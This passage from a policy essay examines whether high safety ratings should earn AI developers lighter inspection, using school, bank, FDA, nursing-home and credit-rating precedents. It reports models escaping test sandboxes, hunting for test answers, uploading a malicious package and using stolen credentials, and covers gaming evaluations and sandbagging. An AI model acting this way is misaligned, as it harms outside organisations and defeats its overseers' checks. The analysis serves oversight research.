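The 17% figure probably makes the exemption look worse than it was. Ofsted started with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection. It used a newer inspection framework that put more emphasis on the curriculum, and it visited soon after the worst of the pandemic. Many of the schools had changed their head teacher or governors since their last inspection, and some had probably been lucky to get the top grade. Ofsted also has an obvious interest in showing that inspections matter.

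Later results were better. According to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024), 30% of the formerly exempt schools that inspectors regraded between 2021 and 2024 kept the top grade. Among all outstanding schools, including those that had never been exempt, the share that kept it rose from 16% in 2021/22 to 39% in 2023/24. Ofsted told Schools Week that there was "no clear reason" for the rise. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* gives several possible reasons. By 2023/24, Ofsted had already inspected many of the schools that had gone longest without a visit. Inspectors may also have become more reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of head teacher Ruth Perry.

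Lighter, ungraded inspections allow a comparison between outstanding schools that used to be exempt and those that never were. In 2023/24, inspectors on these visits doubted that the school still deserved the top grade at 38% of the formerly exempt schools, against 26% of the others. This suggests that the exemption did some harm. But nursery and special schools were never exempt, so part of the gap may come from differences between types of school.

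The old grades still had some predictive value. In 2021/22, 22% of formerly outstanding schools that had a graded inspection fell into the two lowest grades, compared with 39% of schools previously rated good. The gap may exaggerate that value, because Ofsted selects some good schools for graded inspection when it thinks they have declined.

There is little sign that schools worked harder to earn the exemption. The share of schools rated outstanding fell from 20% in 2012 to 19% in 2021, even though 1,400 schools kept the grade without an inspection. This is weak evidence, because Ofsted changed its standards during that period and many schools had other reasons to want the top grade.

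The exemption shows that a rating can go out of date quickly and that a regulator may notice little from a distance. An AI developer's safety rating could lose its value much faster than a school grade, because a developer can replace its main model in months, while a school's staff and methods usually change over years.

### Well-rated banks that examiners visit less often

American bank regulators examine good performers less often but do not exempt them. Examiners judge a bank on areas such as its capital, management and loan quality, and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. By law, they must examine each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it has a good rating, is below a certain size, and meets a few other conditions, such as having enough capital.

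Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the size limit to measure the effect of the longer gap between examinations. They compared banks above and below the limit that met all the other conditions. The limit rose from $250 million to $500 million in assets during the period they studied, so they could check whether something else about banks of a particular size explained the results.

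Banks just below the limit went about 98 days longer between examinations. Rezende and Wu estimated that shortening the gap by 100 days had these effects:

| Measure | Average for the banks studied | Effect of a gap 100 days shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in default or seriously overdue, as a share of all loans | About 1% | 0.64 percentage points lower |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | About 0.4% | 0.09 percentage points lower |
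| Return on equity, a measure of profit | About 12% | 1.68 percentage points higher |

All of these banks already had good ratings, so if the estimates are right, examinations were preventing bad loans even at banks that regulators considered sound.

When Rezende and Wu compared frequently and rarely examined banks without using the size limit, they found almost no benefit from examinations. This is probably because examiners go more often to banks that are already in trouble, which makes frequent examinations look ineffective. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI developers. If a regulator inspected the least safe developers most often, those developers might still have the most accidents, even if the inspections worked well.

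The effect on bad loans is more than half the average, which is a reason for some caution. Banking also differs from AI in that examiners have decades of experience with loans and know which ones tend to go wrong. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, points out that the evidence covers only small American banks and cannot be generalized to large ones. Frontier AI developers are more like large banks, with complicated operations and a lot of money at stake.

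The study also provides some evidence of how much firms value lighter scrutiny. If banks greatly valued a longer gap between examinations, many might keep their assets just below the limit to qualify, but Rezende and Wu found no sign of this. Perhaps banks could not control their size precisely enough, or an extra six months without examiners was not worth turning away business. A small reduction in scrutiny may cause little gaming because it is a small reward, which would also make it a weak incentive to be safe.

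### The FDA's attempt to rate software firms

Schools and banks earn lighter scrutiny for the whole organization. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried rating a company and then reviewing its individual products less closely, which is closer to what an AI regulator might want. In 2017 it started a pilot for medical software companies. It planned to appraise each company's safety culture and development methods, then give companies that did well a shorter review before each new product went on the market. Companies would also have to track how their products performed in use.

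The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives the agency's reasons for ending the pilot without adopting the scheme, many of which were legal. Only nine companies took part, because the FDA would have needed special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The agency could use only one of its routes for approving new devices, which left few products to test. It also could not make companies share more information than the law already required. The FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law.

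The pilot also showed how hard it is to judge a product from its maker's record. The FDA found that an appraisal of the company could not replace a specific review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It thought such reviews were particularly valuable for new and higher-risk devices. It said more work was needed before it could identify even low-risk devices that an appraisal alone could clear.

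Company appraisals were still useful. The FDA learned more from data on how companies found and fixed defects than it would have learned from their written procedures alone. It still hopes Congress will let it use appraisals to shorten product reviews. But when staff tested the idea on products the agency had already reviewed, brief summaries of a company's appraisal raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a simple statement that the company had passed or the full details.

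A letter grade for an AI developer is even shorter than the summaries that confused FDA reviewers. It also applies to the whole company, whose models can behave very differently, as Google's do on Gray Swan's tracker.

The pilot did not test whether the prospect of a shorter review makes companies safer. All the products still went through the normal process, so a good appraisal brought no real reward.

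### Did the top-rated AI developers have little to find?

AI regulators have good reason to save effort. US federal bank regulators had more than 10,000 people working on supervision and related tasks, according to Rezende and Wu, while the people who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter called for a safety unit of 100. But AI regulators also have far fewer organizations to inspect. England has nearly 22,000 state-funded schools, so skipping the best ones can save thousands of visits. If the EU rules cover only 5 to 15 companies, as the drafters assumed, skipping the top three would save only three inspections. Each would be a much bigger job than inspecting a school, but a regulator with so few companies might still be able to examine them all.

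The strength of the case therefore depends heavily on whether high ratings mean there is little to find. Events in 2026 provide a test. The Future of Life Institute's July index, which used evidence collected up to June 3, ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. According to Willison (2026), one of the models had broken out of its isolated environment and searched for the test's answers.

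Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that its models had also broken into the systems of three real organizations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. At least two of the four, the January case and the earliest of the other three, which Willison dates to April, happened before the institute's cutoff. The institute could not have taken them into account, because Anthropic itself did not yet know about them.

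In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, though the instructions said that the model had no internet access. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and tended to misread evidence that their targets were real. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

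Outside pressure helped reveal these cases. Anthropic looked for the first three because of another company's disclosure. It found the fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four, but it might have started that search much later if outsiders had paid less attention.

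According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had also overlooked an eleven-month gap in the automated filters that help stop people using its models for chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have opened well before June 3. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

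Anthropic, the company with the best overall grade, has also had gaps in its reasoning about risk of the kind that outside scrutiny is supposed to find. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's previous risk report, from February, with access to non-public material. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. This is a criticism of Anthropic's argument and does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

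The ratings may still be in the right order. The top-rated developers had serious problems, but low-rated developers may have had more break-ins that they never looked for or never disclosed. As far as is publicly known, nobody has searched xAI's or Mistral's test runs as thoroughly as Anthropic searched its own. If the low-rated developers did have more problems, a regulator could reasonably send them more inspectors, as long as it did not assume that the others were safe.

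More inspections might not have caught the break-ins either. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among about 141,000, so an inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A regulator would have done better to require Anthropic to search all of its records. Testing also has risks, since these break-ins happened during safety tests that an outside partner had built. That is a reason to run tests more carefully, and perhaps to run fewer of the most dangerous ones.

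In its index, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI its best grade for risk assessment partly because OpenAI works with a range of external testers. If a regulator responded to that grade by cutting back on external tests, it would remove part of the reason for the grade.

Ratings can also affect how much developers reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing a lot of new information it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Under rating-dependent oversight, these disclosures could lower Anthropic's rating and bring it more inspections, while a developer that had never searched its records would keep its rating and its lighter scrutiny.

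## Gaming a rating to earn lighter scrutiny

The case for lighter scrutiny assumes that only safe developers get high ratings. A developer that can get a high rating without being safe has good reason to do so, because inspectors will then rarely check it.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming leaves a developer with a better rating than it deserves. Ratings also rise for other reasons, some of which look much like gaming from the outside:

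| Why the rating rose | Example | Underlying safety | Accuracy of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The developer fixes a flaw that let users extract dangerous instructions | Rises | About the same |
| Honest preparation | It writes down safeguards that it already used but had never documented | Unchanged | Improves |
| Error by the rater | A reviewer misreads a report in the developer's favor | Unchanged | Worsens |
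| Gaming | It trains the model to refuse the exact questions in a test, while reworded versions still work | Barely changes | Worsens |

Gaming is hardest to tell from honest preparation, because in both cases the rating rises while safety stays the same. A careful company that publishes little may get a lower grade from the Future of Life Institute than it deserves, and describing its safeguards in public would make the grade more accurate. Publishing the same description would be gaming if the company did not use those safeguards.

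The difference between gaming and error can depend on what the developer knows. The institute's grade for Anthropic was an error, because neither of them knew at the time about the break-ins by Anthropic's models. A developer would be gaming its grade if it avoided searching its records for fear that a search would lower it.

Gaming can be unintentional. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. AI models can adapt to tests in a similar way without anyone telling them to. Intent matters when a regulator decides whether to punish a developer, but an undeserved rating misdirects inspectors even when no one intended it.

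### How developers can game a rating

A developer that knows which tests a rater uses can train its model to pass them. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with several standard benchmarks for GPT-4, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The model's score may then partly reflect familiarity with the questions, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much.

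A developer can also choose which results to disclose, without falsifying any of them. It might test ten versions of a model and report only the best score, or run ten tests and publish only the four that went well.

Some ratings, such as SaferAI's, reward written policies, which a company can adopt without changing what it does. For example, it could set up a safety committee that never meets.

Where several raters compete, a developer can look for a lenient one, but it may get a pass even if they are all strict. Suppose each rater wrongly passes an unsafe developer one time in five, and their mistakes are independent. An unsafe developer that goes to three raters has a 49% chance of at least one pass, and with five raters the chance is 67%. If it gets a pass, it can show that to the regulator without disclosing the failures.

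### Why gaming pays in the worked example

In the earlier example, a regulator inspected low-rated developers with probability 0.8 and high-rated ones with probability 0.1. An inspection cost an unsafe developer 10, and becoming safe cost 5. Now let an unsafe developer buy a high rating by gaming, at a cost of 1:

| Choice | Initial cost | Chance of inspection | Expected loss from inspection | Total |
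|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay unsafe with a low rating | 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Become safe and get a high rating | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay unsafe and game the rating | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

The developer games its rating, and its chance of getting caught in a given year falls from 0.8 to 0.1. An inspector would arrive after ten years on average instead of fifteen months. Becoming safe would be the cheapest choice only if gaming cost more than 4 or the regulator inspected high-rated developers with a probability above 0.4.

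If all twenty developers game their ratings, the regulator sees twenty high ratings and makes two inspections a year, just as it would if they had all become safe. It should notice the gaming quite soon, since every inspection will find an unsafe developer. Gaming is harder to notice when only some developers do it. If five of the twenty do, there is a 55% chance that both inspections in a year will be of safe developers and find nothing wrong.

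Lighter scrutiny is also worth more to a developer that gamed its rating than to a safe one. The developer that gamed its rating gains 7 from the lower chance of inspection, because it avoids most of the losses that inspections would bring. A safe developer gains nothing, or 0.7 if each inspection takes up staff time worth 1.

Suppose instead that the regulator inspected every developer with probability 0.8 and paid a cash prize of 7 to each one with a high rating. A developer that became safe would spend 5 and receive 7, for a gain of 2. One that gamed its rating would spend 1, lose an expected 8 to inspections and receive 7, for a loss of 2. Becoming safe would be the better choice, even though the prize is worth exactly as much to the gaming developer as lighter scrutiny was. However, the regulator would need sixteen inspections a year instead of nine, and would also have to pay the prizes.

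When the reward for a good safety rating is lighter scrutiny, an undeserved rating lasts longer, because the reward cuts back the inspections that would expose gaming. A prize would leave those inspections in place.

### Rewarding only the part of a job that can be measured

A rating can also mislead when a developer uses no tricks. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs that an employer can measure only in part, such as teaching. Teachers paid according to test scores have a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

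Holmström and Milgrom proved that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus for the measurable part of a job. This holds when the measured and unmeasured work compete for the worker's time, the unmeasured work is essential, and the worker would do a reasonable amount of both for a fixed wage. More generally, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the reward should be for any other part that competes with it for time.

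A safety team might spend six months of work a year preparing models for published tests and six searching old records for incidents that nobody has noticed. If both tasks are essential, safety can be modeled as the product of the two figures, which is 36. A regulator then starts to reward high test scores. The team increases its total work to fourteen months, but spends twelve on the tests and only two on the records. Its test scores rise, but safety falls to 24 despite the extra work.

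This result depends heavily on multiplying the two kinds of work. If safety were their sum, it would rise from 12 to 14. The reward could also help if measured work made unmeasured work easier, for example if a tool built to prepare for a test could also search old records. But much of what makes an AI developer safe is hard to measure, including how thoroughly it looks for problems that no test covers. A large reward for a high rating would draw effort away from that work.

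### Nursing homes that report their own results

American nursing homes have had public safety ratings long enough to show how gaming works in practice. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both health programs, rates each home from one to five stars. In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) studied 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013. An earlier version, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016), describes their tests in more detail.

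The rating started with the stars that inspectors awarded. The home then reported its own staffing and quality measures. Five stars on either could add a star to the overall rating, and one star could remove one. A home that inspectors considered average could therefore reach five stars through its own reports.

Nursing homes had a good reason to game their ratings. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while five-star homes made $16.88. For a home with 87 residents, the difference is about $200,000 a year. Some of that gap probably exists because better-run homes are more profitable whatever their rating.

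Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes reporting four or five stars on quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%. The share with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55%, while inspection ratings did not change. This difference is weak evidence of gaming because CMS grades inspections on a curve within each state, so inspection stars could not have risen much even if every home had improved.

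The other tests are more convincing. Homes that reported good results in one year did no better at the next year's inspection (the correlation was −0.094). Han and colleagues also compared the ratings with complaints to the state, a measure that homes do not control. Five-star homes that earned all five stars from inspectors averaged 2.4 complaints. Those that earned three stars from inspectors and two from their own reports averaged 4.1, close to the average of 4.6 for homes that stayed at three stars.

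Homes that got four stars from inspectors were an exception. Those that raised themselves to five had significantly fewer complaints than those that did not, so some self-reported improvements were probably real. Complaints are also a rough measure, since the study counts a complaint about dirty floors the same as one about a medical error.

The published version estimates that 6% to 8.5% of suspected homes had probably inflated their reports. Homes were suspected if they had gained stars from their own reports or did not have unusually few complaints. The researchers inferred the inflation without observing it directly, by modeling how honest homes score and flagging homes with ratings higher than the model could account for. They used cautious statistics, so there may have been more gaming than they found.

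Hospital records provide more direct evidence. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), from the US health department's inspector general, compared homes' reports with falls that put Medicare patients in the hospital. Homes left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls in the year to June 2023, according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls, so families who chose a home for its low fall rate may often have chosen one that hid falls.

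CMS now rates staffing from payroll records, which are harder to fake. Soon after the change, it gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes one star for staffing because they had too many days without a registered nurse or could not prove otherwise, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. The new records still have errors. HHS OIG's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) estimates that homes lacked proper support for about 5% of the nursing hours they reported, though bad bookkeeping could explain some of that.

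Homes stood to gain customers and profit from a better rating, but inspectors still visited them. The researchers could therefore compare the self-reported stars with the inspection results. If five-star homes had been exempt from inspection, the gaming would have been harder to detect.

### Credit ratings that reduce a regulatory burden

In finance, a good rating often brings lighter regulation. Banks and insurers must hold capital to cover possible losses on their investments, and many rules require less capital for highly rated bonds.

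*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models how these rules affect the agencies that issue the ratings. In the model, rewarding high ratings always increases the number of highly rated bonds. A modest reward can make ratings either more or less informative. If the reward is large enough, an agency profits more from inflating ratings than from researching bonds.

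For example, an agency can research ten bonds at a cost of 1 each, and four turn out to be good. Investors trust its judgment, so the issuers of those four each pay 5 for a top rating, and the agency makes a profit of 20 − 10 = 10. Regulators then introduce a rule that saves the buyer of any top-rated bond some money, and the issuer passes that saving on to the agency.

| Regulatory saving per top-rated bond | Profit from honest research | Profit from giving all ten a top rating without research |
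|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 22 | 30 |

When the saving is 3, the agency stops doing research. Investors know its ratings are now uninformative, but they still pay for them because the regulator accepts them. The early version of California's SB 813 could have created a similar market, because a certificate that defeated lawsuits would have been worth buying even if nobody believed the certified model was safe.

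Credit ratings seem to have become less reliable after American regulators gave them more weight. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compared ratings from before and after new federal rules in 1975. Companies rated Baa, near the bottom of the range considered safe, were 19% more likely to drop into the speculative range later if they got that rating after the rules changed. But the rules also made it harder for new agencies to compete, so the extra reliance on ratings may not be the only cause of the decline.

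A recent change to the rules for American life insurers allows a cleaner test. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) studied private ratings, which an agency gives only to the client who pays for them. In 2021, the insurers' regulators went from grouping bonds into six categories to using twenty. An insurer with $100 million of BB- bonds then had to hold $6.0 million of capital against them, up from $4.5 million. If it could get the same bonds rated two notches higher, at BB+, it would need only $3.2 million.

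The large insurers that lost most from the change turned to private ratings more than other large insurers did. They began as early as 2018, soon after regulators announced the plan. If insurers wanted private ratings only for confidentiality, as they say, winners and losers should have used them about equally.

The private ratings were also too generous. Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted or came close to it at a rate of 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. After adjusting for other differences, Drexler and Polacek estimated that private ratings were about one notch too high overall and three notches too high for investment-grade bonds. They found no inflated ratings among riskier bonds. There were only 64 defaults among the privately rated bonds, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

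Investors recognized the extra risk. They demanded about 1.3 percentage points more interest on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated ones with the same grade, partly because the private ones were also harder to resell. Once the researchers accounted for the interest rate, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. The capital rules did not reflect the extra risk because they relied on the letter grade. A regulator that bases inspections on an AI developer's rating could make the same mistake, even if engineers and investors already know the rating is too high.

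The effect faded by 2025, and Drexler and Polacek suggest that new requirements to explain private ratings to regulators may have made inflation harder.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar overall conclusion in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026). According to Institutional Investor, they found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely as publicly rated ones with the same grade to suffer a serious loss of value. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, replied that the Columbia researchers inferred inflation from accounting losses and never observed it directly. They also pointed out that the roughly $4 billion in extra capital the study calls for is only about 0.5% of what the industry holds. KBRA has an interest in defending private ratings, but both points are fair. By KBRA's account, the Columbia evidence is also strongest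 for riskier bonds, whereas Drexler and Polacek found no inflation in those.

High ratings can still be useful to regulators if raters assign them honestly. The economist Matthias Efing modeled a regulator that can either tie banks' capital requirements to credit ratings or ignore the ratings. If rating agencies are honest, the regulator can use the ratings to restrain risky banks without holding back the rest, but if the agencies collude with banks, it does better to ignore the ratings.

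### Choosing the best result on an AI leaderboard

AI developers already compete for places on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the models' scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

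Picking the best score from several versions of a model raises the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. If luck typically moves a score up or down by 20 points, the best of ten equal versions will score about 31 points too high on average. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found a gain of around 100 points from testing ten versions. The researchers then entered their own private versions on the real site and gained an advantage there too, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

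A reasonable defense of private testing is that it helps companies find out which version of a product people prefer. If the versions differ, the winner may really be better, so part of a 100-point gain could be a real improvement. The part due to luck would disappear if the site scored the released model only on new votes.

The Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, and its scores do not affect inspections. But the method would work just as well on a safety rating if developers could take the test privately as often as they liked. They would also have more to gain, since a high safety rating might spare them inspections, while a place on a leaderboard brings publicity.

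### Developers that know more than the evaluator

Even an evaluator that prevents selective reporting can test only for dangers it has thought of. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues modeled an evaluator that knows some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know others. The evaluator announces how it will score models, and the developer then trains its model to get the best possible score.

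If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. The model it trains can then fall short of the one that would be best for society. Adding more tests of kinds the evaluator already knows does not solve this.

The developer's incentives change if the evaluator keeps its tests secret and picks one at random. The developer then has to prepare for anything it thinks the evaluator might ask, possibly including dangers that the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues proved a limit on how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one:

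$$\text{shortfall} \le 4B \cdot d$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task. The distance $d$ measures how much the developer's guesses about the test differ from what matters to society, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (nothing in common). If scores run from 0 to 1 and $d$ is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.2. Once $d$ reaches 0.25, the formula allows a shortfall of 1, the largest possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

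Secrecy also wears off, because each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator looks for. In the version of the model with repeated rounds, the limit becomes

$$\text{shortfall} \le 4B \cdot \frac{m}{m + N}$$

where $m$ is the number of tests revealed so far and $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. If 1,000 tasks matter and the evaluator reveals ten tests a month, the limit after a year is 43% of the largest possible gap. After 34 months, the guarantee is gone. This version assumes that the developer starts out knowing every relevant task and how much each one matters, which is generous.

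Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These answers reflected eight underlying skills, and the simulated evaluator could test only four of them. When the tests were secret, a developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough examples to train on came close to the best possible result. When the tests were published, it fell well short, no matter how many the evaluator used. The worst results came from publishing many tests and rarely updating them, which is how many real benchmarks work.

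The model leaves out some of the most blatant kinds of gaming, such as memorizing answers or hiding results, and assumes that the developer always improves at the tested tasks. The developer's rating can still overstate its safety because the developer can neglect whatever isn't tested, much as Holmström and Milgrom's teachers do. The advantage of secrecy also depends on what the developer believes. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only about cyberattacks and biological weapons will prepare for those and ignore other risks.

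### Can a gamed rating still do some good?

A developer that games a rating often does something useful in the process. Training a model to refuse a test's questions may make it refuse some similar ones. Even a policy that exists only on paper gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to. Some California nursing homes that raised their own ratings had fewer complaints. Some gains on public benchmarks also reflect abilities that carry over to new settings, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

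These benefits may be enough to justify a rating that affects only a company's reputation, as the Future of Life Institute's grades do. If a company improves its grade partly through real safety work and partly through better presentation, the public still benefits from the safety work, though it may trust the company more than it should.

When a better rating earns lighter scrutiny, gaming the rating can increase expected harm even if it makes the developer somewhat safer, because the public loses some of the protection that inspections provide. Suppose an unsafe developer would cause 100 units of harm a year without inspections, and an inspection halves that year's harm by forcing repairs. If the regulator inspects every developer with probability 0.45, the expected harm is 77.5. If the regulator instead ties inspections to ratings, and the developer games its rating in a way that also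 reduces harm by 10%, its chance of inspection falls to 0.1 and the expected harm rises to 85.5. The gaming would have to reduce harm by more than 18% to make up for the lost inspections.

If the regulator had kept inspecting all developers equally and the developer had made the same changes to impress the public, the expected harm would have fallen to about 70. The useful side effects of gaming therefore support publishing ratings more than they support tying inspections to them.

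## Performing worse on purpose

Gaming makes a developer look safer than it is. Some rules reward low scores instead, and a developer can then gain by scoring lower than it could. It might do so for three reasons:

- It understates what a model can do, so that the model stays below a threshold that would bring more scrutiny.
- It keeps a poor safety rating because poor performers get help.
- It holds back a safety improvement because next year's standard will rise to match it.

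In all three cases, people at the company choose the low score. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes "sandbagging", which differs in that the model itself underperforms during a test.

No documented case of an AI developer doing any of this has turned up, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Developers send their comparisons for the EU exemption to the AI Office rather than the public, and a company that delays an improvement leaves little for outsiders to find. The best evidence comes from French employers and Swedish local governments, which had similar reasons to look or stay worse than they could have been.

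### Why low scores help under the EU exemption

The EU Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Although the term refers to safety, the benchmarks in the comparison measure capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, they must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk in question, such as hacking.

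| Result | Effect on the developer's chance of an exemption |
|---|---|
| The new model scores low on capability | Helps |
| The reference model scores high on capability | Helps, because the new model has more room below it |
| The new model has stronger safeguards | Cannot make up for clearly higher capability |
| The new model has weaker safeguards | Hurts, if they could materially increase the risk |

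A developer that built a much more capable model with far better safeguards would still need outside testers, even if the overall risk had fallen. Requiring them is a sensible precaution because safeguards can fail, but it gives developers more reason to report low capability than to do exceptional safety work.

In the earlier example, a flagship model scored 55 on a cyberattack benchmark, and a smaller model that scored 58 could miss the exemption. The developer could close the gap by giving the smaller model fewer attempts or worse tools during the test, or by retesting the flagship with better tools until it scored 58. Neither step would change what the models can do. Retesting the flagship would be legitimate if the developer had learned better ways to bring out a model's abilities and used them on both models. The exemption's conditions do not explicitly require the developer to test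 both models the same way, but an uneven comparison would probably not meet the Code's general requirement for rigorous tests.

A developer could also make the new model worse at hacking. If the ability is gone, the exemption has done some good, because the model on the market is less dangerous. But a low test score does not prove that the ability is gone. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer hacking questions, and someone who gets around the refusals could still use the ability.

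### The Code's checks on weak testing

The Code's drafters anticipated this problem. They required developers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, and to minimize the risk of failing to do so, which the Code calls "under-elicitation". Developers have to adjust the model's tools, instructions and computing time, and try at least as hard as the criminals or other attackers in the relevant scenario would. They also need enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. These rules apply to the quick benchmarks too, because the Code requires them under the same measure as the other tests.

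The Model Report must explain how the developer ran each relevant test and drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Suppose a model refused 10% of the tasks on a benchmark, which lowered its score. Five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one refusal, while 50 would have a more than 99% chance.

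Samples are less useful if the developer gave the model poor tools, because an examiner would have to work out from what the model did what it could have done with better tools. The AI Office could compare the developer's methods with the best available or run its own tests, but either would take skilled staff. Outside evaluators would be well placed to notice weak testing, but a developer that gets the exemption does not have to use them.

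Comparisons with rivals give developers another way to look less dangerous. The Code lifts its security duties for a model if anyone can download a more capable one, so a developer benefits from a low estimate of its own model's capabilities or a high estimate of the other's. Companies also make such comparisons voluntarily. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had safety frameworks that factored rivals' models into judgments of risk. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

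Williams and colleagues point out that companies know little about each other's models and may exaggerate the performance of their own in what they publish. One developer's marketing could therefore help another argue that its model adds little risk.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labor law shows what can happen when a threshold brings new duties. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a spike in the number of manufacturing firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive, as one would expect if some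 could have grown but chose not to.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. In their model, a firm either stops at 49 employees or grows to at least 59, where the extra business makes up for the duties. An AI developer would face a similar choice. If its model were slightly above a capability threshold, it could give up a little performance to avoid the scrutiny, but if the model were far above the threshold, it would have to give up too much.

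The spike may reflect how firms report their size more than how they hire, though. Garicano and colleagues took most of their evidence from the headcounts on firms' tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records, using the same definition of size. The spike disappeared, because many firms with more than 49 employees had been reporting 49.

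Firms report their size inaccurately for many reasons, and about half of those below the threshold reported too few employees. Around the threshold, the share rose to about 70%. The errors also followed a pattern that carelessness would not produce. Firms with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the reported number to 49.

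Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and even prison. They also found a break at 50 employees in payroll data, although it was less clear. But Askenazy and colleagues explain that a wrong headcount on a tax return brings no tax penalty, and that tax and labor inspectors pay little attention to it. Errors in payroll declarations can bring heavy fines, so firms seem to have misstated their headcount on tax returns instead.

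Under-reporting headcount also helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% where the reported headcount passed 49, but hardly changed where the real full-time equivalent headcount, which the law uses, reached 50. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and is not public, so unions and employees often had to rely on the reported figure. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast afterwards as firms that did not, which suggests that few of them were actually limiting their growth.

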